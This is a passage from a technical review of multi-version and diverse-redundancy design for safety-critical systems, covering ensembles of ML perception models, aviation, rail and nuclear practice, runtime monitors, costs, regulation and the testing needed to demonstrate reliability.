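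Altered images did not help with these signs. The first network misread 31 of the 45 after Machida rotated them by 20 degrees. It failed to recognise the same 3 signs in the original and all three altered versions, and it recognised only 13 signs in all four.

Machida recommends using several models mainly to detect errors, since a disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. This can cause many false alarms. With the three algorithms on digits, comparing answers would expose at least 43 of the network's 109 errors, but it would also raise false alarms on 330 digits that the network had classified correctly. With the three architectures, it would expose at least 60 of the deeper network's 89 errors and raise 145 false alarms. The comparison works better when all the models are good.

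### Coverage and certainty for object detectors

Counting whole images is too coarse for object detectors. If a detector finds nine of ten pedestrians, the image counts as an error, just as it would if the detector had found none. Nagao and Machida therefore proposed versions of coverage and certainty that count objects instead. For each image, they list all the real objects and all the false boxes that any detector draws. An error is a missed object or a false box, and they define:

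coverage = 1 − (errors that every detector makes) / (real objects and false boxes)

certainty = 1 − (errors that at least one detector makes) / (real objects and false boxes)

They then average each measure over all images. In the earlier example of an image with a person, a bike and a dog, both detectors found the person and only one found the bike, so coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Nagao and Machida treat coverage as the upper limit and certainty as the lower limit of the reliability any voting rule could achieve. The upper limit is hard to reach because a voting rule has to work without information about which detector is right.

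Coverage can also rise when a detector gets worse. Suppose an image contains two pedestrians, and two detectors both find the same one and miss the other. Coverage is 1/2. If one of the detectors also draws two boxes around empty road, the list grows from two items to four. The detectors still share only one error, so coverage rises to 3/4. The false boxes count as errors that the other detector could correct, even though they add nothing useful. Certainty falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so an engineer should look at both numbers.

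Nagao and Machida tested the measures on 2,000 images from each of five cameras in CARLA, a driving simulator. They scored the detectors by *mean average precision* (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and draws fewer false boxes. Of the five detectors they scored individually, RetinaNet did best at 0.588, followed by FCOS at 0.570, RT-DETR at 0.530, YOLOv8n at 0.522 and SSD at 0.427.

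They then tried all 35 trios from a pool of seven detectors. Under the consensus rule, which keeps an object if at least half of the detectors find it, the best trio scored 0.571. It combined RetinaNet, FCOS and RT-DETR, the three most accurate of the detectors with individual scores. Keeping every box worked slightly better, with the best trio reaching 0.593, only 0.005 above RetinaNet alone.

A group of four detectors (YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet and FCOS) did better, scoring 0.609 when the system kept every object that at least two of them had found. This is a small but real gain over the best single detector. Adding SSD as a fifth detector reduced the score to 0.559 but raised coverage from 0.950 to 0.956, so anyone choosing by coverage alone would have picked the worse system.

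Coverage is still useful for a first selection. Across the 35 trios, its correlation with mAP was 0.72 when the system kept every box and 0.61 under the consensus rule. But the pair with the highest coverage, FCOS and SSD, had an mAP of 0.551 when the system kept every box, lower than FCOS alone. A designer should compare the finished system with the best single detector before deciding to use more than one.

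Using one detector with several cameras lowered the score under every voting rule. YOLOv8n scored 0.522 with the centre camera alone. With all five cameras, spaced 30 centimetres apart, it scored 0.387 if the system kept every box and 0.308 if all five results had to agree, although coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903. The scoring explains part of the loss, since Nagao and Machida compared every box with the objects in the centre camera's image. A nearby pedestrian appears in a different place in another camera's image, so a good box can count as an error. A real car would have to convert the boxes to a common viewpoint before voting, and the experiment does not show how well several cameras would work after that step.

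### Weighted voting on traffic signs

Gao and colleagues found a case where combining models beat the best single model. They trained three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same German traffic signs. They used half of the 12,630 test images to set the voting weights and the other half to compare the results. They classed an error as severe if it could cause a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80.

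| System | Accuracy | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Soft vote | 98.32% | 14 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote was better than the average model, which scored 96.56%, but worse than EfficientNetB0. The comparison slightly understates what majority voting can do, because the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest network, whenever all three disagreed. Soft voting, which adds up the networks' confidence scores, did better than any single network. With weights that favoured the safer networks, it made about 17 fewer errors than EfficientNetB0 on 6,315 images.

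Severe errors were few enough for chance to matter. When Gao and colleagues split the images differently, EfficientNetB0 made 16 severe errors with 98.16% accuracy, and the weighted soft vote made 14 with 98.35% accuracy. The vote did better in both splits, but the reduction in severe errors fell from six to two.

The researchers also tested *adversarial attacks*, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image so that a network misreads it. The stronger attack they used, projected gradient descent, repeats small changes to make an error more likely. They compared the voting systems with AlexNet alone, which makes voting look better than a comparison with the best network would. At the lower of two attack strengths, the weighted soft vote had 62.20% accuracy on the German signs, compared with 46.90% for AlexNet and 56.77% for VGG16, the best single network under this attack. Voting therefore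 gained about 15 percentage points over AlexNet and 5 over VGG16.

The voting rule made a much larger difference to the number of severe errors. Under the same attack, EfficientNetB0 alone made 118 severe errors, the weighted soft vote made 48 and the majority vote made 338. The majority vote made almost three times as many as EfficientNetB0 despite its higher accuracy, perhaps because AlexNet's prediction was used when all three networks disagreed.

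Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Arabic traffic signs, where the networks were already very accurate. The weighted soft vote scored 99.65%, compared with 99.56% for the best network, and neither made a severe error. These results support weighted soft voting on images like those used to choose the weights, but do not show how the weights would perform in different weather or with another camera, where the networks' confidence scores might be less reliable.

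### Restoring damaged models

The studies so far deal with errors a model learned in training. A model can also change after training, for instance if a cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer's memory or an attacker alters the model's weights. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues studied systems that protect against such damage by regularly reloading each model from a safe copy, which they call *rejuvenation*.

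Researchers trained AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet to recognise German traffic signs, with accuracies of 96.0%, 92.1% and 93.0%. To imitate damage, they replaced one weight in each network with a random value, which reduced accuracy to between 75% and 77%. They then used these results in a mathematical model of a system that runs for a long time. In the model, a healthy network becomes damaged after an average of 1,523 seconds (about 25 minutes), and a damaged one stops responding after the same average time again. The system always restarts a network that has stopped. With periodic restoration, it also reloads one randomly chosen network every 300 seconds. Each reload takes about half a second.

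| Design | Reliability without periodic restoration | Reliability with it |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two versions | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three versions | 0.903 | 0.953 |

These values are calculated, and the single version represents the average of the three networks. AlexNet, the best of the three, would start from a healthy accuracy of 0.960 instead of the average of 0.937. The two-version system does best because it gives no output when its networks disagree, which Wen and colleagues count as safe. They note that the result would not hold where no output is dangerous.

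The three-version figures are also too high. They come from a formula that differs from the one Wen and colleagues give earlier in the paper, apparently because of a misplaced bracket. The later formula gives three healthy networks a reliability of 0.989, whereas the earlier one gives about 0.947, which is lower than the accuracy of AlexNet alone. In the printed results, three damaged networks are more reliable (0.927) than one healthy and two damaged networks (0.816).

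One of the study's more useful findings is that a single version with periodic restoration is more reliable than three versions without it. Correcting the error would not change this finding, because it would lower the three-version results. Restoration is simple, and a designer can use it with either design. Its benefit depends heavily on how often damage occurs, and a network damaged every 25 minutes would be under constant attack or running on very poor hardware.

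Reloading a network does not remove anything it learned wrongly. Identical copies already protect against random memory faults, so different versions are not needed for that. Different versions are more useful against an attacker who exploits a flaw in one software library, if the other versions use different libraries.

### Fifteen language models on one legal test

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, the largest group in these studies, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Each question had four options and one correct answer, and the models had no internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and the average was about 0.746. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843.

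The vote therefore scored about 10 percentage points above the average model and about 6 below the best. Three other models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, also did better than the vote. If 15 models with the average score had failed independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

Shared errors explain most of this gap. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random from the three wrong options would match only a third of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, however, if the 87% is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify the right answer when only a minority of models gave it.

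Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability must come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus. That is fair for these 15 models, but the vote gave the weakest, which scored below 0.6, as much influence as the strongest. A vote among the four best might have done better, but the result for all 15 does not show whether it would.

The researchers also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The strongest models formed one group even though different companies made them, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that buying models from different companies is not enough to make them different. It does not prove that the strongest models share more errors, since two models that are nearly always right must agree on most questions. Nogueira and colleagues found some benefit from mixing models that write code,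 but there too, no combination was more reliable than the best model alone.

Some questions were impossible for any of the models to answer properly. Several referred to a legal document that the researchers had not supplied, and others depended on court rulings made after the models were trained. Adding another model with the same information would not remove these shared causes of failure. In a vehicle, the equivalent would be a parked truck hiding a sign from the only camera.

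A legal test is only indirect evidence about control systems. It measures how well language models recall facts from text, and many of these models probably learned from much of the same text. The networks in a vehicle usually do a narrower job with images or other sensor data, and their designers can choose the training images and sensors to make them differ. The legal questions are mostly separate, while a control system receives a stream of similar inputs, so one difficult scene may cause many errors in a row. The test also counts every question equally and gives no credit for declining to answer. A braking system may encounter some scenes thousands of times more often than others, and it may be able to stop safely when its models disagree.

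## What aircraft, rail and nuclear designers chose, and what a second version costs

Aircraft and reactor designers had to choose between one version and several long before anyone measured how trained models fail together. Their designs usually combine identical copies, different hardware and channels that do the same job in a different way, and rarely rely only on separate teams writing the same program.

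### Flight computers at Airbus and Boeing

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with a digital electrical flight control system. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, describe its two types of flight computer, which have different processors and manufacturers. Each type has a control channel and a monitoring channel that run different software, so the system contains four different programs. If the two channels of the active computer disagree by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the system isolates that computer and another takes over. One computer is enough to fly the aircraft. Three would meet the safety requirements, but Airbus added a fourth so that the aircraft can take off with one out of order.

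Airbus developed all four programs to the strictest civil aviation software standard of the time and treated the differences between them as an extra precaution, not a substitute for careful programming. The aircraft also has a mechanical backup for the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, but the electrical system must meet its safety objectives without relying on this backup.

By December 1992, the A320 fleet had flown 1.5 million hours and had once lost both computers of one type. The air conditioning had failed, and a batch of those computers contained a component that did not fully meet the required temperature range. The other type took over, whereas a third computer of the first type might well have overheated too. But because the cause was a hardware weakness, the event is not evidence that the four programs fail on different inputs.

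The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each containing three computing lanes with different processors. The processors need different compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions, so a compiler fault should affect only one lane in each computer. Ashmore and colleagues report that different teams developed the lanes' software, all in Ada, but that most of the dissimilarity comes from the processors and compilers.

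On an earlier Boeing project, the 7J7, programming teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that their independence was irreparably compromised, according to an article by Boeing's Y. C. Yeh that Ashmore and colleagues cite. Each answer moves the teams toward the same interpretation of the requirements. A clearer specification reduces the number of questions, as it did in the Iowa/Rockwell landing experiment, but the teams still share that specification.

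The 777 selects the middle value of the computers' outputs. If three commands for a control surface are 2.0, 2.1 and 15 degrees, the middle value is 2.1, and the 15-degree command is ignored. Unlike a majority vote, this rule does not need two outputs to match exactly. It can tolerate two wrong outputs if one is too high and the other too low, but it fails if both are wrong in the same direction. A mistake in the requirements could make all three outputs wrong in the same direction.

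Ashmore and colleagues conclude that designers cannot rely on design diversity to protect against shared software failures. But the records of the two aircraft do not show whether the benefit of diversity was large or small, because neither manufacturer claimed a figure for it.

### Three computers that failed at one touchdown

On 14 June 2020, an Airbus A330 flown by China Airlines landed in Taipei after a flight from Shanghai. At touchdown, the aircraft's three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously. It lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, which all help it stop. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

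The Taiwan Transportation Safety Board's investigation traced the failures to the check inside each computer. The command and monitoring channels ran slightly out of step. At touchdown, the rudder control switched from its flight rules to its ground rules while a pilot was moving the pedals, and for a moment the two channels calculated rudder commands that differed by more than permitted. The first computer treated this as a fault and shut down. The other computers applied the same check under the same conditions and shut down too.

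Ariane 5 had lost both its inertial units in a similar way, when identical units applied the same shutdown rule on the same flight. On the A330, however, the trouble started when a comparison meant to make each computer safer raised a false alarm. More computers of the same type would not have helped much. A different type, with different timing or a different tolerance, might have kept working, but a designer could not have counted on it.

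Ashmore and colleagues note that this software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles and that the problem had not been observed at any other time. Any practical test programme would probably miss an event that rare, and we can infer little from it about how often another version would have failed at the same moment.

They describe two other cases in which identical copies failed together. At the British air traffic company NATS, a hidden software fault shut down both a primary flight server and its standby, which ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. In the other case, every computer in a military aircraft failed and restarted as the aircraft passed the speed of sound. It had enough momentum and mechanical control to coast until the computers restarted, and the pilot didn't notice.

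Restarting worked in the military aircraft because the cause of the failure lasted only a moment. Ashmore and colleagues therefore recommend matching the protection to the type of failure: restarts for brief conditions, separate sensors when one particular input value triggers the fault, and wide, imaginative testing for unusual conditions that last. Restarts do nothing for a neural network that keeps no memory of earlier images.

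### Reactors and railways

Canada's CANDU reactors have two shutdown systems that stop the nuclear reaction by different physical means. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Each has its own sensors and logic and can shut down the reactor on its own. If the rods jam, a second program for releasing them would not help, but the liquid would still work.

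American rules contain a similar principle. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), states that US reactors need two independent systems "of different design principles" for controlling the nuclear reaction, and that one of them must use control rods. The second system must control the changes that come with normal, planned changes in power, but it does not have to be a fast shutdown system like CANDU's.

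Railway interlockings prevent signals and track switches from sending trains into each other's path. In Alcatel's Elektra interlocking, one channel works out the commands and a second, running a separate rule-based program, checks them against safety rules. A command takes effect only if both channels approve it. This avoids the problem described earlier, in which voting combines three safe plans for two free platforms into one that admits three trains. A checker that examines the complete plan can reject any unsafe combination of signals.

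### Monitors and backups around an AI model

Engineers can use similar arrangements when adding an AI model to an aircraft. Fenn and colleagues discuss these arrangements in terms of aviation's development assurance levels, which run from A, the strictest, to E and set how rigorous the development process must be.

| Arrangement | What happens when the model fails | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
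| Single channel | nothing else corrects it | the model has to meet the whole safety requirement |
| Model with a monitor | the monitor blocks or flags the output | the monitor has to recognise an unsafe output |
| Model with a backup | the model hands over to the backup | the model has to recognise its own failure |
| Model with a monitor and a backup | the monitor switches to the backup | both have to work wherever the model may fail |

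For conventional software, aviation practice allows a main function at level A and an independent backup at level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing this for AI, with the model at level C and a conventional backup at level A. The weak point is the handover to the backup. A computer crash is easy to detect, but a network that misses a truck still produces normal-looking output, which gives no sign that the backup is needed.

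Adding a separate monitor addresses this weakness. The combination is called *runtime assurance*, and Fenn and colleagues cite compelling evidence that it works in aviation. If the monitor and backup have to meet level A, however, current practice allows the model to stay at level C only if the monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the model in all operating conditions and no failure of the model can disable the monitor. Separate hardware may meet the second requirement, but Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet the first for an AI function. Designers may also claim this reduction only once, so they cannot use another safeguard elsewhere in the aircraft to lower the model's level again.

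Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes monitors by what they observe:

- An environment monitor checks whether the model is working in the conditions it was built for. A light meter could switch off a sign detector at dusk.
- A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the model, such as a low confidence score.
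- A behaviour monitor checks the output or limits its effects, for example by keeping a robot inside a fenced area.

Each type of monitor has a weakness. A light meter cannot detect an unfamiliar sign in good light. Confidence scores come from the model itself, and Adelard warns against treating them as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations. Some monitors use machine learning to recognise inputs unlike the training data, but these are as hard to assure as the model. A behaviour monitor can be simple if it limits the model severely, but such limits remove some of the reasons for using AI.

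Another approach is to replace uncertain outputs with cautious ones. If a model is unsure how slippery a road is, the car can assume the worst case and drive as if the road were icy. Fenn and colleagues point out that this requires a known worst-case value and a reliable measure of uncertainty. If the model is confident in a wrong estimate, the car won't fall back on the worst case. The method suits quantities such as friction better than questions such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, because a car that always assumed there was one would not move.

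### When a different kind of channel beats a second network

Adelard considers it unlikely that a conventional system can serve as a backup for an AI component, because if conventional software could do the task, the designer would use it in the first place. This argument is convincing when the backup has to do everything the model does. But a backup often needs only to recognise danger and take a safe action, which can be much easier.

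On the taxiway, for example, a conventional channel could compare the aircraft's position with a map of areas it must not enter. The channel would not need to see signs, so rain, snow, low sun and mislabelled training images would not affect it. It would fail for other reasons, such as a lost satellite signal, an outdated map or a temporary closure missing from the map.

Such a channel can be useful even if it is less reliable than a second network. Suppose two networks each miss 4% of signs, and the second misses half of the signs that the first misses, an overlap close to what Machida measured between two networks reading digits. Together they miss 2%. If the map channel fails 10% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the network's errors, one network and the map together miss 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%. Even if the map failed on 30% of the signs that the network misses, the pair would miss 1.2%,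 still less than the two networks. A simple channel may also be easier to prove correct, which changes how much testing the pair needs.

Bloomfield and colleagues tried a mixture of channels on a modified golf cart in the TIGARS project, which studied the safety of autonomous road vehicles. The cart measured distance with a stereo camera and with LiDAR, a sensor that times reflected laser light. A neural network recognised objects in the camera images. Two distances are too few for a majority vote, so the cart used the LiDAR distance once the network had found a vehicle, and checked it against the camera distance. This made the LiDAR distance depend partly on the network, because the cart might not use that distance correctly if the network missed a vehicle.

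Laboratory tests revealed problems that had not appeared in a fully simulated world. The network often classified a panel with a picture of a car as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. The LiDAR was meant to cover the camera's blind spot, but in some positions it missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. Different sensors do not cover each other's weaknesses automatically, and engineers have to check that each one works where the other fails. (Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the small room may have caused some of the errors, because they had to scale down the cart's distances and speeds.)

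Other tasks leave less room for a conventional channel. A map does not show a worker waving the aircraft away, and a LiDAR measures the shape of a speed-limit sign but not its number. Without a different kind of channel, the designer can use a second network and accept some shared errors, restrict the system to easier conditions, or have it hand over to a person. Adelard expects the handover will usually be to a person. Relying on a person gives up much of the benefit of automation, and it works only if the person notices the problem in time. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether operators who have only monitored a plant for a long time could still step in.

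Conventional software can sometimes check an answer it could not have produced. Adelard gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design or a sequence of actions, which engineers test on a simulation of the plant. The model can be wrong most of the time as long as the check reliably rejects bad proposals. This approach suits planning and design better than emergency braking, where there is no time to try again.

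### What an extra version costs

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) compares the costs of several safety designs. It rates each type of cost from 0 (none) to 3 (significant or difficult) and adds the ratings. One design keeps a single version and measures its rate of dangerous failures.

| Cost | One version, measured failure rate | Model with a safety monitor | Three or more different models |
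|---|---|---|---|
| Initial development | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hardware | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Work after retraining | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 11 |

The ratings are the researchers' rough judgements, and the totals count every type of cost equally. The low difficulty rating for monitors assumes that a conventional monitor can recognise dangerous outputs, which Fenn and colleagues and Adelard both doubt for many AI functions. The rating for a single version may also be too low, because the rarer dangerous failures have to be, the more testing it takes to measure their rate. The table is more useful as a list of costs than as a ranking.

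Developing a second version in conventional software means paying a second team of programmers, though both teams can use the same specification and some of the same tests. Trained models need less programming, but a designer who wants the second model to differ substantially from the first may have to collect and label a separate set of images. Training again from a different random start costs much less but gives less diversity.

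**Computing and delay.** The three networks in Afrin and Machida's image experiment would take about 16 milliseconds per image if run one after another. On three processors, they would take about 8, because the voter has to wait for the slowest network. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about a quarter of a metre in the 8 milliseconds saved. The delay is small in this case, but the extra processors need space, power and cooling.

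Recovery blocks can save computing, but they have drawbacks. Ashmore and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which professional programmers built a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines. The recovery blocks dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures (74%), but they made the program larger and slower and increased its memory use.

**False alarms.** If either channel can trigger the safe action, the system acts on false alarms from both. The TIGARS golf cart sometimes braked for an object at a safe distance, and a single brake instruction always brought it to a complete stop before it would accelerate again. Bloomfield and colleagues propose reacting only after several brake signals in a row, which would reduce unnecessary stops but delay necessary ones. Adelard notes that operators may learn to ignore a sensor that often raises false alarms,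 which can cause them to miss real ones later.

An unwanted safety action can also be dangerous. The NRC gives the example of an emergency cooling system that starts in only one of its divisions while the display shows that it has started fully. Operators may need longer to understand this than if the system had not started at all. A second channel that can trigger such a system needs protection against triggering it by mistake.

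**Maintenance.** When a requirement changes, engineers have to change every version and test the combination again. Adelard points out that even a small change to the data can alter a trained model's behaviour in apparently unrelated situations, so an update requires much more retesting than a typical correction to conventional software.

Bloomfield and colleagues measured this effect on a network that classifies internet traffic as clean or as an attack. They trained it on about 400,000 communication sessions, then retrained it with another 400,000 and tested both networks on 170,603 more. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the old one had classified correctly. They call these errors *regression faults*.

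The accuracy figures imply about 3,900 errors before retraining and 1,700 afterwards. Retraining therefore corrected about 3,000 errors and added 784, so nearly half of the remaining errors were new. In a multi-version system where a network recognises objects that a LiDAR misses, retraining could improve the network's overall accuracy but make it miss those objects too. Engineers therefore have to measure how much the two channels' errors overlap after every update to either channel.

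Judging by the same figures, the old network could serve as an inexpensive second version. The new network was wrong on about 1,700 sessions, and the old network was also wrong on only about 900 of those. But the two networks disagreed on roughly 3,800 sessions, or 2.2%, and the system would need a way to decide which one was right. Ashmore and colleagues warn against keeping an old version in service if the new one corrects a safety problem.

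### Several versions or one good version

*N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (Hatton, 1997) argued that building several versions can be a better investment than spending the same money on improving one. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting improved reliability about 18-fold despite the versions' shared failures, which Hatton argued was more than known methods could improve a single program. Three programs should cost no more than about three times as much as one, and a project would struggle to make one program 18 times more reliable for that money. The argument is weaker if the buyer can pick out one of the best programs, or if voting improves reliability as little as it did in the NASA experiment.

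Van der Meulen and Revilla studied over 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. As Ashmore and colleagues report, they found that the benefit of several versions shrinks as the individual versions become more reliable. This seems to conflict with Bishop's calculation, in which voting helps most when few versions contain faults, but Bishop assumes that versions contain faults independently of one another. If careful work removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the ones that many programmers make, better versions will share more of their remaining failures. Most of the programs came from hobbyists or students, so the size of the effect may differ in aviation software.

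Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020), in *N-Version Programming for ML Components*, argue that the old objection about cost does not apply to trained models, because software can generate many different models with extra computation but no extra programming. They suggest running tens or even hundreds of them together. Neural networks also have more room for improvement than carefully written software, since they are often right only 75% to 90% of the time.

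Their evidence comes from a mathematical model rather than working systems. The model divides each network into a part that all the networks share and a part that differs, and assumes that the differing parts fail independently. In one calculation for speech recognition, with a starting accuracy of about 77%, they set the diversity at 50% and accepted any answer that two networks agreed on. Adding networks always helped under that rule, but when they required a majority, it helped only up to a certain number of faults.

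The rule that needs only two matching answers is hard to apply to a large group, because among a hundred networks, two will often agree on a wrong answer and another two may agree on the right one. Gujarati and colleagues leave it to later work to establish whether networks can be as different as the model assumes. Measurements since then, such as the Colombian law test, give little support for that assumption.

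Cheap training therefore removes only one of the costs Hatton weighed. A hundred similar networks still need a hundred times the computing of one, and the designer still has to pay for different data, labels or sensors to make them fail on different inputs. If the budget allows only one extra channel, a different sensor or a conventional check will often be a better choice than another network trained on the same images.

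### What regulators give credit for

Aviation authorities do not accept diversity as a reason to skip other work. Ashmore and colleagues explain that under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers usually cannot measure how dissimilar two versions are or how much protection they gain. Developers therefore normally use dissimilar versions as protection in addition to the standard's other activities. According to the standard, work done before the versions separate, such as writing the requirements, can also introduce errors into all of them.

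Under NRC guidance, an applicant has to assess how a shared design fault in digital safety equipment would affect the plant, then show that the resulting failure can be prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little risk. If the failure is a significant risk and other measures are inadequate, the plant must have a diverse means of protection. This can be an automatic system or a person using separate controls. It can also perform a different function from the failed equipment, provided the same fault is unlikely to disable it.

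Since 2023, the NRC has let applicants use risk calculations to argue that they do not need diverse automatic equipment, so diversity is now one accepted answer to common-cause failure and no longer a fixed requirement. The NRC also mentions a published method for scoring a system's diversity, but tells its reviewers not to accept a score as the sole justification because nobody has benchmarked the method.

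Applicants can use diversity inside the system, among other methods, to remove a shared failure from further consideration. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could defeat the function, or engineering tools whose failure could affect them all. Two neural networks would have trouble meeting these criteria if they used the same camera, labels or training software.

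Applicants who rely on testing must test every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. This is feasible for a very simple device but not for a camera-based network. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. These criteria do not exclude AI altogether, because applicants may propose other approaches.

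In the UK, Adelard's report applies the principle that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. A designer can argue that the plant tolerates any output of the AI, that other components or people prevent its errors from causing harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it adds. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods on systems that inform, advise or have limited control before attempting full autonomy. Adelard wrote the report under contract, and its recommendations to ONR are not ONR policy. For conventional software, an international group of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers states that designers currently choose diverse methods by engineering judgement, with limited support from research.

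Guidance on AI is less settled. Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that work under way in aviation had produced candidate objectives, mostly about the development process, but not yet an agreed way to demonstrate that an AI component is safe enough. For cars, Morikawa and Matsubara found no rule that reduces the safety requirements for each network when several are used, except an existing procedure for dividing a requirement between independent elements. They suggest that simultaneous errors by three different models might count as a *safe fault*, a category in the car standard ISO 26262 for combinations of three or more independent faults that need no further protection. The models would have to fail independently, and the experiments with trained models do not support that assumption. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which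 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

Bye doubts that nuclear shutdown systems are ready for AI, since the industry has been wary of even conventional digital equipment there. He writes that an AI system that is right 94% of the time may be good enough for some uses, but nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. He sees more scope for AI where a conventional system runs in parallel and the safety claim rests on that system. The AI could then improve the plant's normal operation without having to meet the reliability target for shutdown.

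## How much testing a reliability claim needs for one version and for several

The most direct evidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000 is a long series of realistic tests without a failure. The same formula gives the number of tests needed for a single version and for a complete system of several versions, so a second version can make a system safer without making its safety any quicker to demonstrate.

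### Failure-free tests of one version

A version with a pfd of p passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so 1,000 successes are weak evidence that a version is any better than that. Its chance of passing 4,603 tests is just under 1%. To claim with confidence C that the pfd is below p, an engineer chooses n so that a version with a pfd of exactly p would pass with probability 1 − C:

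(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed pfd | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.000001 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Reducing the claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) tenfold takes about ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more.

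Here, 99% confidence in a reliability claim means that a version worse than the claim would have had at most a 1% chance of passing. It does not mean that the claim has a 99% probability of being true, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains.

A version also has to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass. If its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.0005, half the claimed limit of 0.001, it has only a 10% chance of passing 4,603 demands without a failure. At a pfd of 0.0001, the chance is 63%. An engineer can plan in advance to allow one failure, but the test then needs about 6,640 demands.

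### The conditions behind the formula

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state that each test case must be as likely in testing as it is in operation.

The tests must also be independent. Successive video frames are not, so 10,000 frames from 100 journeys are closer to 100 tests than to 10,000. The model must stay the same too, because retraining produces a new version, and successful tests of the old version do not automatically count for the new one.

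Finally, the engineer needs a reliable way to recognise failures. If the checking procedure misses half of them, 4,603 apparent successes support a pfd of only 0.002, not 0.001. For images, a person usually has to supply the right answer. At ten seconds per image, 4,603 images take about 13 hours, and 4.6 million take more than six years of full-time work.

### Why testing cannot reach the smallest probabilities

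Some systems have targets far below those in the table. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider systems whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. At one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, the average time between failures is about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

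Correcting faults as they appear does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which repairs had reduced a program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to 0.0008. They assumed that the program would keep improving at the same rate and would process only one input per minute in use. On those assumptions, it would reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after about 17 repairs. Finding the last of those faults would take 42 years, even if testing ran a thousand times faster than real use.

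Reliability is also hard to show by testing for road vehicles, although the target is less extreme. Salako and Zhao give the US rate for human drivers in 2013 as 1.09 fatality events per 100 million miles. By the formula above, an automated car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars, had driven just over 20 million miles.

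Using several versions could reduce the testing needed if the versions failed independently, but the experiments with many versions of one program contradict that assumption. Suppose tests show that each of three versions fails on one execution in a million. With independent failures, a majority vote would fail with probability 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution. At one execution per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which Butler and Finelli count as ultrareliable. Without independence, the failures could overlap so much that the vote fails with a probability of up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per execution, or about 0.5% per hour.

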